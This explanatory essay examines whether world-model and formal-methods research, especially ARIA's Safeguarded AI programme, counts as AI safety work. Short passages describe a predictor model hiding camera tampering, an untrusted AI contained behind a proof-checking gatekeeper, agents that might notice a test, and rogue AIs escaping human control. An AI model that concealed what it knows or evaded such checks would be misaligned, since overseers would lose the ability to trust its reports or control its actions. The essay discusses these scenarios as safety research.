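# How world-model and formal-methods research is counted as AI safety work

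## What are world-model and formal-methods projects, and why is their status disputed?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes. Much of it studies AI systems directly, for example by testing language models for dangerous behaviour or examining a network's internals to explain its outputs. But some of the work that people fund and count as AI safety comes from older parts of computer science. Researchers in these areas build models of how an environment changes, design programming languages for reasoning about probability, and write tools that prove software and machine controllers correct. Other people regard the same projects as ordinary computer science, or as capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI systems able to do more.

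These lines of work developed separately. They appear together in safety discussions largely because a 2024 proposal, guaranteed safe AI, draws on all of them.

### World models

A world model is a representation that predicts how an environment changes. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, describes the simplest form as a model that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can use such a model to predict the results of several plans and compare them before committing to one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding working models of the physical world in their minds. It also credits Richard Sutton's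 Dyna architecture of the early 1990s, which joined learning a model, planning with it and acting in a single loop.

Researchers now use the term "world model" so loosely that, according to the Shanghai team, there is no consensus on what one is or what it should predict. A computer vision researcher may mean a video generator and judge it by how real the frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) asks whether the model improves an agent's score. The most important distinction for deciding what counts as safety research, however, is whether a person can read the model.

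Most current work concerns predictors that neural networks learn from data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines them by their function, which is to predict how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve, given a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. Robots and game-playing agents use these predictors to plan, and developers use them as training simulators. What the predictors learn is stored in millions of numerical weights, which nobody can check line by line.

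In the other sense, a world model is an explicit set of equations, rules or program code whose variables stand for things people can name, so a reader can dispute an assumption and change it. A neural network can write this kind of model. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the rules of a game and records of a few randomly played matches, and had it write a Python program that simulates the game. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions with the recorded moves, and the language model revised its code until every test passed or the budget ran out. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts simulation of this kind, which people can verify, with the "opaque latent states" of neural predictors.

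Accurate prediction is not enough to make a model suitable for a safety argument. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) gives the example of a driving model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions. A safety engineer also needs to know how the risk changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, and when the assumptions behind the original tests stop holding. Zou argues that most world models do not include these limits and causal relationships.

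### Probabilistic programming

Probabilistic programming is a way of writing explicit models that include uncertainty. The user writes the model as a program, and general-purpose algorithms draw the inferences. Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, adopt a definition with two ingredients. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and can condition on observations, which means restricting attention to the cases that fit what someone has actually seen. Their opening example is a coin that may be biased. In words, a five-line program for it might run:

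1. Pick the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. Flip a coin that has this bias.
3. Observe that the flip came up heads.
4. Check whether the bias is greater than 0.7.
5. Report the probability that it is.

Before the flip, the answer would be 0.30. After one head it is 0.51, because coins with a high bias produce heads more often and so account for more of the cases that fit the observation. A computer can approximate this figure by running the first two lines many thousands of times, discarding the runs that gave tails, and calculating what fraction of the rest have a bias above 0.7. This method becomes impractical with larger models. An exact answer generally requires summing over every combination of hidden values, so much of the field's research is on finding good approximations.

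The same method works on more complex problems. To read a Captcha, the distorted string of letters that websites use to keep out bots, a programmer writes a program that turns text into Captcha images and then conditions it on a particular image. The output is a set of possible strings with their probabilities. In one example from van de Meent and colleagues, noise made a B indistinguishable from an R, and the output was split between the two readings. This is useful for anyone who wants a system whose output reflects its uncertainty.

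People built these tools for reasons other than safety, however. Statisticians had BUGS, a language of this kind, by 1995, and later Stan. DARPA, the American military research agency, supported three of the *Introduction*'s four authors at Oxford through a programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advanced Machine Learning. The *Introduction* presents the technique as a toolchain for "next-generation artificial intelligence" that would do for probabilistic models what automatic calculation of gradients did for deep learning.

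### Formal verification

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does so. The specification defines precisely which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable, and proving that the system meets it is called formal verification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases tried, a proof covers every case that the mathematical model allows.

A water tank that must not overflow shows how this works. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, already called it the classical example, and Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, work through it in detail. Write *x* for the amount of water in the tank, *m* for the most it can hold, and *ε* for the longest time that can pass before the controller acts again. The model is a loop. At each turn the controller measures *x* and sets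 a flow *f*, positive for filling and negative for draining, within the limits

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*.

The amount of water then changes at rate *f* for at most *ε* seconds, never going below zero, before the controller acts again. The specification is that 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m* at all times if the tank starts in that range.

The proof goes turn by turn. Suppose the tank is within its limits when the controller acts. Before the next turn the water can rise by at most *f* times *ε*, and the upper limit on *f* makes this no more than *m* − *x*, which is exactly the room left. So the tank is still within its limits at the next turn, and the same argument applies again, however long the system runs. If a 100-litre tank holds 99 litres and the controller acts at least every two seconds, the limit permits an inflow of half a litre per second, enough to fill the tank to the brim and no further. (The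 lower half of the specification comes almost free. The model contains the assumption that a tank cannot hold less than nothing, so the controller deserves no credit for it.)

This result covers every controller that keeps to the limits, however it picks the flow. Engineers can therefore let a neural network choose the action and have a small monitor check the choice against the proved limits. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this approach to a neural network that drives a car on a highway, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes earlier work that wrapped a reinforcement learner in a "verified safety sandbox".

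The proof does not establish that the real tank behaves like the model. If the controller in the example stalls, so that four seconds pass between turns instead of two, the tank overflows by a litre. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a controller that never stalls. Mitsch and Platzer list other ways the model can be wrong: a valve may fail, a sensor may misread, and their equation ignores the influence of the water level on the flow. If the real system does not fit the model, they write, "all bets are off". Their remedy is to compare each new reading with what the model predicted from the last one, and to hand control to a proven fallback when the two disagree. Watching only for an overflow would catch the problem too late to prevent it. Even this remedy gives a guarantee only if someone can bound how far the real tank strays from the model.

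Programs that search for proofs are often large and may contain errors, so it helps if they also produce a proof certificate, a record that a small trusted program can check to confirm that the property holds. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes a version of this called proof-carrying code, in which a compiler delivers a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. The recipient can check the proof instead of trusting whoever produced the code. This is useful because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, as *Keel* (2026) notes in presenting a certificate checker for the core of an operating system. The recipient still has to trust the checker and its rules of logic, which is why Keel's developers verified the checker too. The size of proofs can also be a problem, and an earlier project in the same area, ExoBPF, ended after its proofs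 turned out to be very large. For AI safety, the attraction is that people could accept a program from an AI system they did not trust, so long as it came with a certificate.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues combined these pieces under the name "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. Each approach has three parts. The world model is a mathematical account of what the AI system does to its surroundings, and the safety specification sets out, also in mathematics, which of those results people will accept. The verifier then produces a proof certificate, which other people can audit, showing that the AI meets the specification "relative to the world model". *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with two of the idea's proponents, describes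 the hope as AI safe enough that people would no longer really need to worry. The water tank is a small example of the scheme. For anything less predictable than a tank, the world model would have to represent uncertainty, so a probabilistic program is a natural candidate. The guarantee would then be a bound on the probability of an unacceptable outcome.

The phrase "relative to the world model" makes the guarantee conditional. If the world behaves as the model describes, the AI's effects stay within the specification with at least the stated probability. A proof cannot show that the world does behave that way, and it cannot fix a poor specification. For example, the tank's specification covers only the level in the tank, so a controller that drained the tank into the cellar below would satisfy it.

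Critics doubt that anyone can meet the condition outside engineered settings. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. A commenter replies that the fundamental physics of everyday matter is completely known, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The second point seems stronger, since knowing the laws that govern particles does not give anyone a usable model of a cell, let alone a city. People are even harder to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how one would produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model certain to include everything a person might do, or a specification under which an AI would not exploit that psychology. That is nearly the whole problem for a system that affects the world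 mainly by talking to people. The objections are much weaker against verified controllers and software, where the models are small and engineers know them well.

### The dispute

People can agree that these techniques are useful and still dispute whether they count as AI safety work, because the techniques were useful before AI safety existed as a field, and to people with other aims. By 2014, the verification tool built by Mitsch and colleagues had been used in case studies of train control, cars, air traffic and robotic surgery. This was safety work in the engineering sense, unrelated to the dangers of advanced AI.

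The techniques can also make AI agents stronger. Lehrach and colleagues' agent used a program written by a language model to search ahead through possible lines of play, instead of asking the model for moves. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar result in Connect Four, where a language model that planned with its own code beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. These are small board and card games, but the results show that a readable, checkable world model isn't guaranteed to have only protective effects.

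*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the overlap. It proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. By that result, building better world models is progress toward general agents, whatever the builders intend. But the proof also yields methods for recovering the model from an agent's behaviour, which could help people inspect the agent or limit what it can do.

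Often one component serves both safety and capability. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a warehouse delivery robot that learns a world model while a verifier checks it. When traffic patterns shift and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier's feedback can block a risky change in the robot's behaviour. Delgrange also proposes using that feedback as a reward to train a language model to write better programs, so that agents adapt faster to new surroundings. Funders with a safety budget could reasonably support this agenda, as could funders who only want more capable robots.

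The case for counting such work as safety research is that serious safety proposals depend on it. Guaranteed safe AI needs all its components, and other proposals have similar needs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. It would combine a world model that generates theories with a machine that uses them to answer questions, both with an explicit notion of uncertainty, and could serve as a guardrail against riskier agents. The case against is that much of the underlying research would happen anyway, for commercial or scientific reasons, and that not every step in the long process leading to a safety proposal is itself safety research. Some critics go further and call it safety-washing, which means presenting general AI progress as safety work. A milder term is safety-adjacent,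 for work that could help make AI safe but was not clearly begun for that purpose or would go ahead regardless.

Funders, survey researchers and AI laboratories all have to decide whether this work counts as AI safety, for different reasons. A funder must decide whether a proposal belongs in a safety budget, as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency did with a £59 million programme built around these ideas. Survey researchers estimate how many people and how much money go to AI safety, and their totals depend heavily on whether they include researchers who would describe themselves as logicians or statisticians. At an AI laboratory, the label affects which team does the work and how much safety research the company can publicly claim to do.

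## What tests could decide whether a project is safety work?

People who disagree about whether a project is AI safety work often have different tests in mind. Five tests account for most of the disagreement. Each counts a project as safety work if:

1. the people doing it chose it mainly in order to reduce harm from AI systems (purpose);
2. someone can write down the steps by which it would reduce a named AI risk, and an informed reader finds the whole chain credible (theory of change);
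3. the grant, programme or team that pays for it classes it as AI safety (institution);
4. it lowers the risk from AI at a given level of capability by more than it raises the risk by bringing greater capability sooner (safety relative to capabilities);
5. it would not have happened, or not for years, without money set aside for AI safety (counterfactual).

### The evidence each test needs, and how it fails

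Evidence of purpose comes from grant proposals, the introductions to papers and the researchers' other work. Proposals are the weakest evidence, since anyone applying to a safety fund has a reason to mention safety. A researcher's purpose can also change. The profile *Fernando Rosas*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a career that moved from communications networks to complexity science and computational neuroscience, and recently turned fully to AI safety. If a researcher used the same mathematics before and after such a move, the purpose test would count it as safety work only after the move. A good purpose also doesn't show that the work will help anyone.

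The evidence for a theory of change is a written chain of steps from the project to a particular risk, with some support for each step. The main problem is that a long chain can be unlikely to work even when each step is likely to. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of working, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain has a 17% chance. A reader who checks the steps one at a time can easily miss this.

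The chain may also belong to a programme rather than to the projects inside it. For example, the goal in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions. The programme's web page lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to jointly produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. That definition could probably still be completed if any one project failed, so a strong case for the programme isn't automatically a strong case for each project.

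The institution test is the easiest to apply, because it needs only a list of grants or a paper's acknowledgements. It becomes unreliable when a funder changes its headings without changing the work. An older copy of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI", while a newer copy describes using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. Both list the same projects. In August 2026 ARIA also merged the wider heading, "Mathematics for Safe AI", into one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". No active funding changed, according to a note on Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), but a survey that searched for the word "safe" in that heading would have missed the whole group.

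Comparing safety with capabilities is much harder. It requires estimating both effects in the same unit, and people disagree even about whether faster progress in AI adds risk. Researchers can check whether scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability, but a theory of programming languages has no benchmark. The comparison also ignores the size of the benefit, so a project that improves safety only slightly passes if it adds no risk.

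ARIA's plans show how closely the two effects can be linked. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) suggests that a verifier should ideally supply a gradient, a signal of which small changes would make a system easier to verify, so that developers could use it in training. This could produce systems that people can check and that also perform better, as with the delivery robot in Delgrange's proposal, whose verifier also supplies reward. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* now describes a toolkit with which fleets of AI agents would produce formally verified work at unprecedented speed and scale, which software companies would also want for commercial reasons.

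The useful evidence for the counterfactual test is earlier papers, other sources of money, and what happened to similar applicants whom the funder turned down. The answer is always an estimate, because nobody can observe the same project without its grant. It also depends on whether "without safety money" means without this funder or without any safety funder. The test is good for judging a grant but poor for deciding whether a subject counts as safety, because it can reject research that is plainly about safety. For example, work on honest chatbots fails the test if companies would pay for it because customers want them, although a safety researcher would immediately recognise it as safety work.

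### Four ARIA projects and a video model

Two of the four projects come from ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a list of 15 "opportunity seeds" (grants of up to £500,000 outside the main programme). The other two are among the 22 theory projects. ARIA's lists give only titles and leads, so the descriptions below are based on the researchers' papers where there are any, and otherwise on the problem named in the title. The verdicts on the two seeds are therefore less certain, and a detailed proposal could change them.

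Francis Rhys Ward leads a seed called "Formalising and Mitigating the 'Eliciting Latent Knowledge' Problem". Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the problem, which they consider central to aligning powerful AI. Suppose that developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, and then search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model could contain the information that this had happened while its predicted images showed nothing wrong. The problem is how to train it to report what it has represented internally, including events off screen. (The model in this example is itself a learned world model.)

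Ciaran McCreesh's seed is "End-to-End Verification for Constraint Programming". In constraint programming, a user states a problem as a set of unknowns and rules, and a general-purpose solver looks for values for the unknowns that satisfy all the rules. A school might use it for a timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once. The school can check any timetable the solver finds, but it has to trust a result that no timetable exists unless the solver also produces a proof certificate. "End-to-end" would normally mean that the guarantee covers everything from the user's statement of the problem to the final answer, including any translation in between. McCreesh was working on solvers that produce proof certificates by 2022, with support from the Royal Academy of Engineering.

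Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard lead "Modal Types for Quantitative Analysis of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs". A type is a label, such as "whole number" or "list", that lets a computer catch errors in a program before running it. The types in this project also carry quantities, such as the maximum number of steps a computation can take. Binder, Corfield and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea in *Categorical Models of Amortized Cost*, a paper from the project, using a queue stored as two lists. Adding an item to the front list takes one step. Removing an item from the back list takes none unless that list is empty, in which case the program first rebuilds it by reversing the front list, which takes roughly one step per item. The analyst counts two steps for each addition, one for the addition itself and one set aside for a later reversal. The steps set aside cover the reversals,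 so *n* operations never take more than 2*n* steps, even though a single removal may be slow. The types keep track of the steps set aside. The rest of the paper describes the mathematical structure that any such system must have, and the team checked part of it in the proof assistant Lean.

A forerunner of the project comes closer to AI. Rajani, Barthe and Garg (2024), in *A Modal Type Theory of Expected Cost in Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, use the same kind of accounting to bound the mistakes of simple learning algorithms. One of these predicts, say, whether a share price will rise, by picking an expert at random in proportion to a weight and copying the expert's answer. After each round it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − *η*, where *η* is the learning rate. Write *φ*(*t*) for the total weight at the start of round *t*, and *L* for the chance of a mistake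 in that round. Then

*φ*(*t* + 1) = *φ*(*t*)(1 − *ηL*) ≤ *φ*(*t*)e^(−*ηL*),

and taking logarithms gives

*L* ≤ (log *φ*(*t*) − log *φ*(*t* + 1))/*η*.

Adding up the rounds cancels all the weights except the first and last. If four experts start with equal weights and one is never wrong, the total weight cannot fall below a quarter of its initial value. With *η* = ½, the algorithm then makes fewer than three mistakes on average, however long it runs. This is a very small example of a quantitative guarantee about a learning system.

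The fourth project is Rosas's "A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models via Multi-Scale Compositional Abstractions". Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes (Filan 2024, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*). *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri 2025) applies it to testing AI agents in simulation before release. Accurate simulations take a lot of computation, but a simulation only has to reproduce the relation between the agent's actions and its observations. For example, a simulator for a simple robot can leave out the planet's quantum physics.

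Rosas and colleagues found that the most compact models can require negative "probabilities", which nobody can sample or easily interpret, so a tester has to choose between a smaller model and a more readable one. They also identified the smallest predictive model that an agent could compute as it goes along. Finally, they showed when a tester can run a model backwards from a bad outcome to look for its causes. These results assume a model that perfectly reproduces the agent's experience, and no one has such a model for a complicated environment.

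By contrast, a hypothetical company might train a neural network on video and robot actions to predict the next frames, then use it to generate practice scenes for its robots. This is an ordinary use of such a network.

### How the projects score

| Project | Purpose | Theory of change | Institution | Safety relative to capabilities | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
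| Constraint programming | No evidence | Weak | Yes | Unclear, both effects small | Probably not |
| Modal types | No evidence | Weak | Yes | Unclear, both effects small | In part |
| Computational mechanics | Yes | Plausible | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| Learned video model | No | Weak | No | Probably not | No |

The latent knowledge project is easy to classify as safety work because the problem comes from AI alignment and its definition includes the risk. The project might also advance capabilities, since a model that reports what it knows would be a better product. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had published the problem years before ARIA took it up, so another safety funder might have paid for Ward's work if ARIA had not. A funder with no interest in AI safety seems less likely to have done so.

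Computational mechanics does nearly as well, but mostly because of how this team is using it. According to MATS, the grant aims to find efficient ways of building world models to test AI agents before deployment. This is only a short step from a named risk, since testers who see an agent do something dangerous in a simulation can keep it from being deployed. The work may also address the worry that a clever agent would notice the test. Rosas and colleagues argue that in principle no agent, however capable, could tell the compressed model from a full simulation, but the weak point of this argument is that it assumes a perfect model.

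The concern about capabilities is more serious here because the same formalism describes both the tester's model and the model an agent forms for itself, and a smaller world model could reduce the compute needed for planning. Whether the project helps safety more than capabilities depends on who uses it, which the researchers cannot control.

The tests disagree most about modal types. The queue paper is AI safety research by the institution test, because its acknowledgements name the Safeguarded AI programme, but its introduction and conclusion don't mention AI. Its theory of change depends on the whole programme: the types become part of a language, engineers implement the language, AI systems write world models and proofs in it, and the operators of powerful AI agree to rely on the result. ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that was meant to develop the machine learning,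 so the later steps now depend more on other people. "Weak" seems a fair description of this theory of change, though the result about learning algorithms shows that it has some substance.

The modal types project falls in between on the counterfactual test. Rajani and others published the type system it builds on in 2021, two years before Dalrymple's document opened ARIA's work in this area, so the line of research did not need safety money to begin. ARIA's grant may still have led to the latest results sooner, or paid for some that nobody would otherwise have produced.

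Constraint programming fails the counterfactual test more clearly, because McCreesh had other support for closely related work. It also shows the problem with counting by institution, since much the same research was ordinary computer science in 2022 and became safety research when a different funder paid for it. One possible theory of change is that certificates would let people use a solver that an untrusted AI had written or modified. But the obvious users are people planning timetables and delivery routes, and the danger they face is a software bug.

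The video model fails almost every test, but its theory of change is rated "weak" rather than "none" because its owner could also use it to test robots for dangerous behaviour. In principle, that is the first step of Rosas's chain, but Zou's example of the driving model showed that realistic frames are not enough for a safety argument. A project should therefore not pass just because it builds world models that could be used for testing, since every maker of simulators would then count as a safety organisation.

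### A yes-or-no label, a fraction or several tags

Anyone adding up money or people needs a rule for turning these mixed results into a number. The simplest is a yes-or-no label. Another is to count part of a grant, say 30%, toward the total. A third is to give each grant several tags, such as "paid from a safety budget", "safety purpose" and "formal methods", and let readers choose which to add up.

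In an invented example, a £1 million grant pays four full-time researchers to design a probabilistic programming language. The undisputed part of the field totals £4 million and 20 full-time equivalents (FTE), and the grant is the only change from last year.

| Rule | Money in the total | FTE in the total | Growth of the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label: yes | £5 million | 24 | 25% |
| Label: no | £4 million | 20 | 0% |
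| Fraction: 30% | £4.3 million | 21.2 | 7.5% |
| Tags | £4 million or £5 million, by tag | 20 or 24, by tag | 0% or 25%, by tag |

How a surveyor counts a single grant can therefore determine whether the field appears stagnant or booming. The yes-or-no rule distorts the total more as borderline cases accumulate, because its errors can all be in the same direction. If a surveyor counts only grants that are at least half safety work, ten grants like this one add nothing to the total, whereas fractional counting would add £3 million.

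A fraction such as "30%" can mean several things. It might be the share of working time that the team spends on safety questions, which the team could report. It might be the surveyor's probability that the grant is safety work at all. In that case it is wrong to say that £300,000 of a £1 million grant "went to safety", since the true figure is either £1 million or nothing, but a sum over many grants will be about right if the probabilities are well calibrated. It might also be a discount for usefulness, with the project worth 30% as much to safety as a dedicated one, or the share of the work that would not have happened without safety money. These figures can differ, so a total that mixes them has no clear meaning. For the modal types project, the share of working time might be near zero and the share that depended on safety money fairly high.

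A yes-or-no label counts a mixed project as either 100% or 0% safety work, which is usually harder to defend than an estimate such as 30%. No one can defend choosing 30% over 20% or 40%, so a range would reflect that uncertainty better than a single percentage or a yes-or-no label.

Tags keep the most information, and the table of test results is already a set of them. But tags don't produce a total. They also overlap, so adding them up would count the same £1 million two or three times, and a reader who wants a large figure can pick the broadest tag. For field accounting, it is probably best to tag every grant and publish a low and a high total, with the rule for each. This takes more work than assigning a single label, and someone still has to read the proposals.

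### Is "safety-adjacent" a usable category?

Constraint programming and modal types seem to belong in a third category, "safety-adjacent". A safety-adjacent project has some theory of change but falls short on the purpose test or the counterfactual test.

The usual definition is too loose. It requires only that the work could help make AI safe, which includes the video model and a good deal of other computer science. It doesn't distinguish a project whose researchers have said they had other aims from one whose researchers nobody has asked. It also accepts projects that fall short on either purpose or the counterfactual, though a funder should treat the two cases differently. A project begun for safety reasons that would go ahead anyway has little need for a safety grant, but one begun out of mathematical curiosity might be a bargain if it is useful for safety and no one else will pay for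 it.

The category becomes usable with stricter rules. A surveyor could require a written argument linking each project to a named AI risk, record which test the project failed, and report its funding separately from the main total. "Unknown" would need its own entry so that missing evidence was not counted as a finding. Under these rules, modal types would narrowly qualify. Constraint programming would not qualify until someone wrote down how it connects to a named risk, and the video model would be excluded unless its owner could show how realistic frames would support a safety argument.

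This is enough for a survey, because readers can add the separate line to the total or leave it out. But a funder has to decide whether to pay for the project, and calling it "safety-adjacent" only postpones that decision. To decide, the funder has to estimate how much the project would reduce risk and how much of it would happen without the grant.

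## How did a £59 million British programme come to count as safety research, and does it still?

Safeguarded AI began as AI safety research by almost any definition. ARIA set it up in 2024 to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, with a design that relied mainly on mathematics for protection. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part, changed the programme's director and shifted its applications toward cybersecurity. Much of the mathematical research has continued as before, so the debate is now about its purpose.

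### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, explained the reasoning in a thesis that ARIA published in February 2024 and later revised. It began from a statement by leading AI researchers and company heads that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dalrymple thought existing safety methods could not prevent it. Developers test a model on a finite list of questions, or ask skilled users to provoke it into unsafe answers, and release it if the results look good. But other users will ask different questions and can link models together in ways no tester tried. ARIA wanted a guarantee that the probability of harm would stay within a stated limit across an infinite range of starting conditions.

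The gatekeeper was supposed to provide it. For an electricity grid, one of the applications ARIA suggested, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
2. A powerful AI system, which its operators isolate because they don't trust it, designs a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
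3. A small program checks the proof certificate. If the check fails, nobody deploys the controller.
4. Once the controller is running, a monitor and a more cautious backup controller stand by, as with the water tank.

The powerful AI never acts directly on the grid. The model, the specification and the checker protect people, which is why so much mathematics counted as safety research. Nobody had a language that could express all three for systems as different as epidemics and power grids, and a single application might have to cover both, since a lockdown changes when people use electricity. Dalrymple proposed category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, as the foundation.

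Control theory, the study of how to steer changing systems, came in because it already had certificates for the kind of claim a gatekeeper needs. One kind that the thesis lists is the supermartingale, a quantity that does not rise on average. Here is an invented example. A controller cools a machine well enough that each minute the temperature falls by one degree with probability 2/3 and rises by one degree with probability 1/3. The machine starts 10 degrees below its limit. Write *d* for the number of degrees still to go, and let *V* = 2^(−*d*). When the temperature rises, *V* doubles, and when it falls, *V* halves, so the average value of *V* after the next minute is

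(1/3)(2*V*) + (2/3)(*V*/2) = *V*.

At the limit *V* equals 1, and at the start it is 2^(−10), or 1/1024. A quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 1024 chance of ever reaching 1024 times its starting value. So the chance that the machine ever reaches its limit, however long it runs, is below one in a thousand. For a real system the hard part is finding a suitable *V*, and operators can leave that to an AI system they don't trust. (The bound is only as good as the figures of 1/3 and 2/3.)

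### A demonstration meant to change minds

A safe controller for one grid doesn't protect against an AI system that someone else builds without a gatekeeper. Dalrymple's answer was to change what governments and companies thought was possible.

ARIA's first thesis contains a simplified game in which players decide whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of greatest danger is over. Their choice depends on how many years of research this would take and what share of AI's profit they could earn in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated the perceived figures at the time as 30 years and 3%. At those values, the players would not want an agreement even if they could get one. After a successful programme, the perceived figures would be 13 years and 6%, and joining would become rational for each player, provided the others joined too.

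The figures are illustrative, but the game shows what ARIA was funding. A better-run grid would be useful in itself, but its main value for AI safety was as evidence that could lead to a consensus and then to an agreement. ARIA controlled only the production of evidence. The thesis also said that verified systems could make civilisation more resilient, and so less vulnerable to "rogue AIs" that escape human control. This second benefit became more important later.

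### Who received the money

The 22 theory projects went mostly to mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and ARIA lists 16 as led from universities. Without the programme's name, a reader would probably classify most of them as logic from their titles. At least nine titles use terms from category theory, and only six contain the word "safe", "safety" or "safeguarded". One project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, is on supermartingale certificates.

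The programme also funded researchers well outside mathematics. ARIA chose six teams from law, economics, policy and philosophy to work on questions such as whose preferences a safety specification should reflect. One studies "law-following AI", and another applies social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Nine more teams explored applications. Oxford researchers led two of these, and the University of Oxford's announcement was headlined *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

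ARIA announced the larger sums separately:

| Announced | Purpose | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Software platform and user interfaces | £14.2 million |
| April 2025 | Up to five teams to write plans for a machine-learning organisation | £1 million |
| April 2025 | The machine-learning organisation itself | £18 million, later moved to tooling |
| By November 2026 | Eight cybersecurity projects | £22 million |

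The first figure comes from a funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and the others from ARIA's own documents. Together they add up to £55.2 million. If the whole programme still costs £59 million, that leaves £3.8 million for the 37 teams in theory, social science and early applications, or about £100,000 each. This seems low for teams of academic researchers, so either the announced sums overlap or ARIA has spent more than £59 million. The total of these announcements is therefore not a reliable measure of spending.

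The £18 million award had by far the strictest conditions. ARIA wanted a single non-profit organisation in Britain to develop the AI that would write models, search for proofs and train controllers. It excluded for-profit companies and would not let a university host the work directly. Applicants had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources and explain how they would keep the results from leaking, because a system that can reliably meet any specification can also meet a harmful one. They also had to predict how much of their progress would have come from general improvements in AI anyway, which was in effect the counterfactual test. Within months, ARIA had decided that the whole area failed that test.

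### The change of course in November 2025

Dalrymple explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with this. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without it. Dalrymple had already concluded that ARIA would more likely than not award the £18 million to nobody. When Dalrymple mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

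The money went to the tooling. The original tools were for controllers of physical systems such as power grids, but ARIA now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well.

This was a sensible way to handle a grant that had lost its purpose, and funders don't often cancel their largest award before making it. But the reasoning also raises doubts about the rest of the programme, because if AI companies will soon produce systems that can write models and find proofs, they may also produce the tools for doing so. Dalrymple would presumably reply that companies have less reason to build a shared, open foundation than a better model. That claim about companies' incentives is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet.

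A few months later ARIA also dropped the next stage of the applications area, which would have built products for physical systems. It gave a different reason, which did more damage to the original idea. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to customers, through a gatekeeper instead of a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that developers might not openly release AI with dangerous uses. ARIA concluded that events had proved the assumption wrong. A gatekeeper is a much less useful safeguard if people can use the same AI without one.

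The nine existing application teams could finish their work. One, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built models of how it operates.

### Should AI companies train on the toolkit?

In the same interview, Dalrymple said that AI companies were eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on. Proving that a firewall is correct would be one such task. ARIA planned to publish the toolkit's code openly, so that the leading companies could use it to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". This is capabilities work in the ordinary sense of the term, and the director of a safety programme offered it as a benefit.

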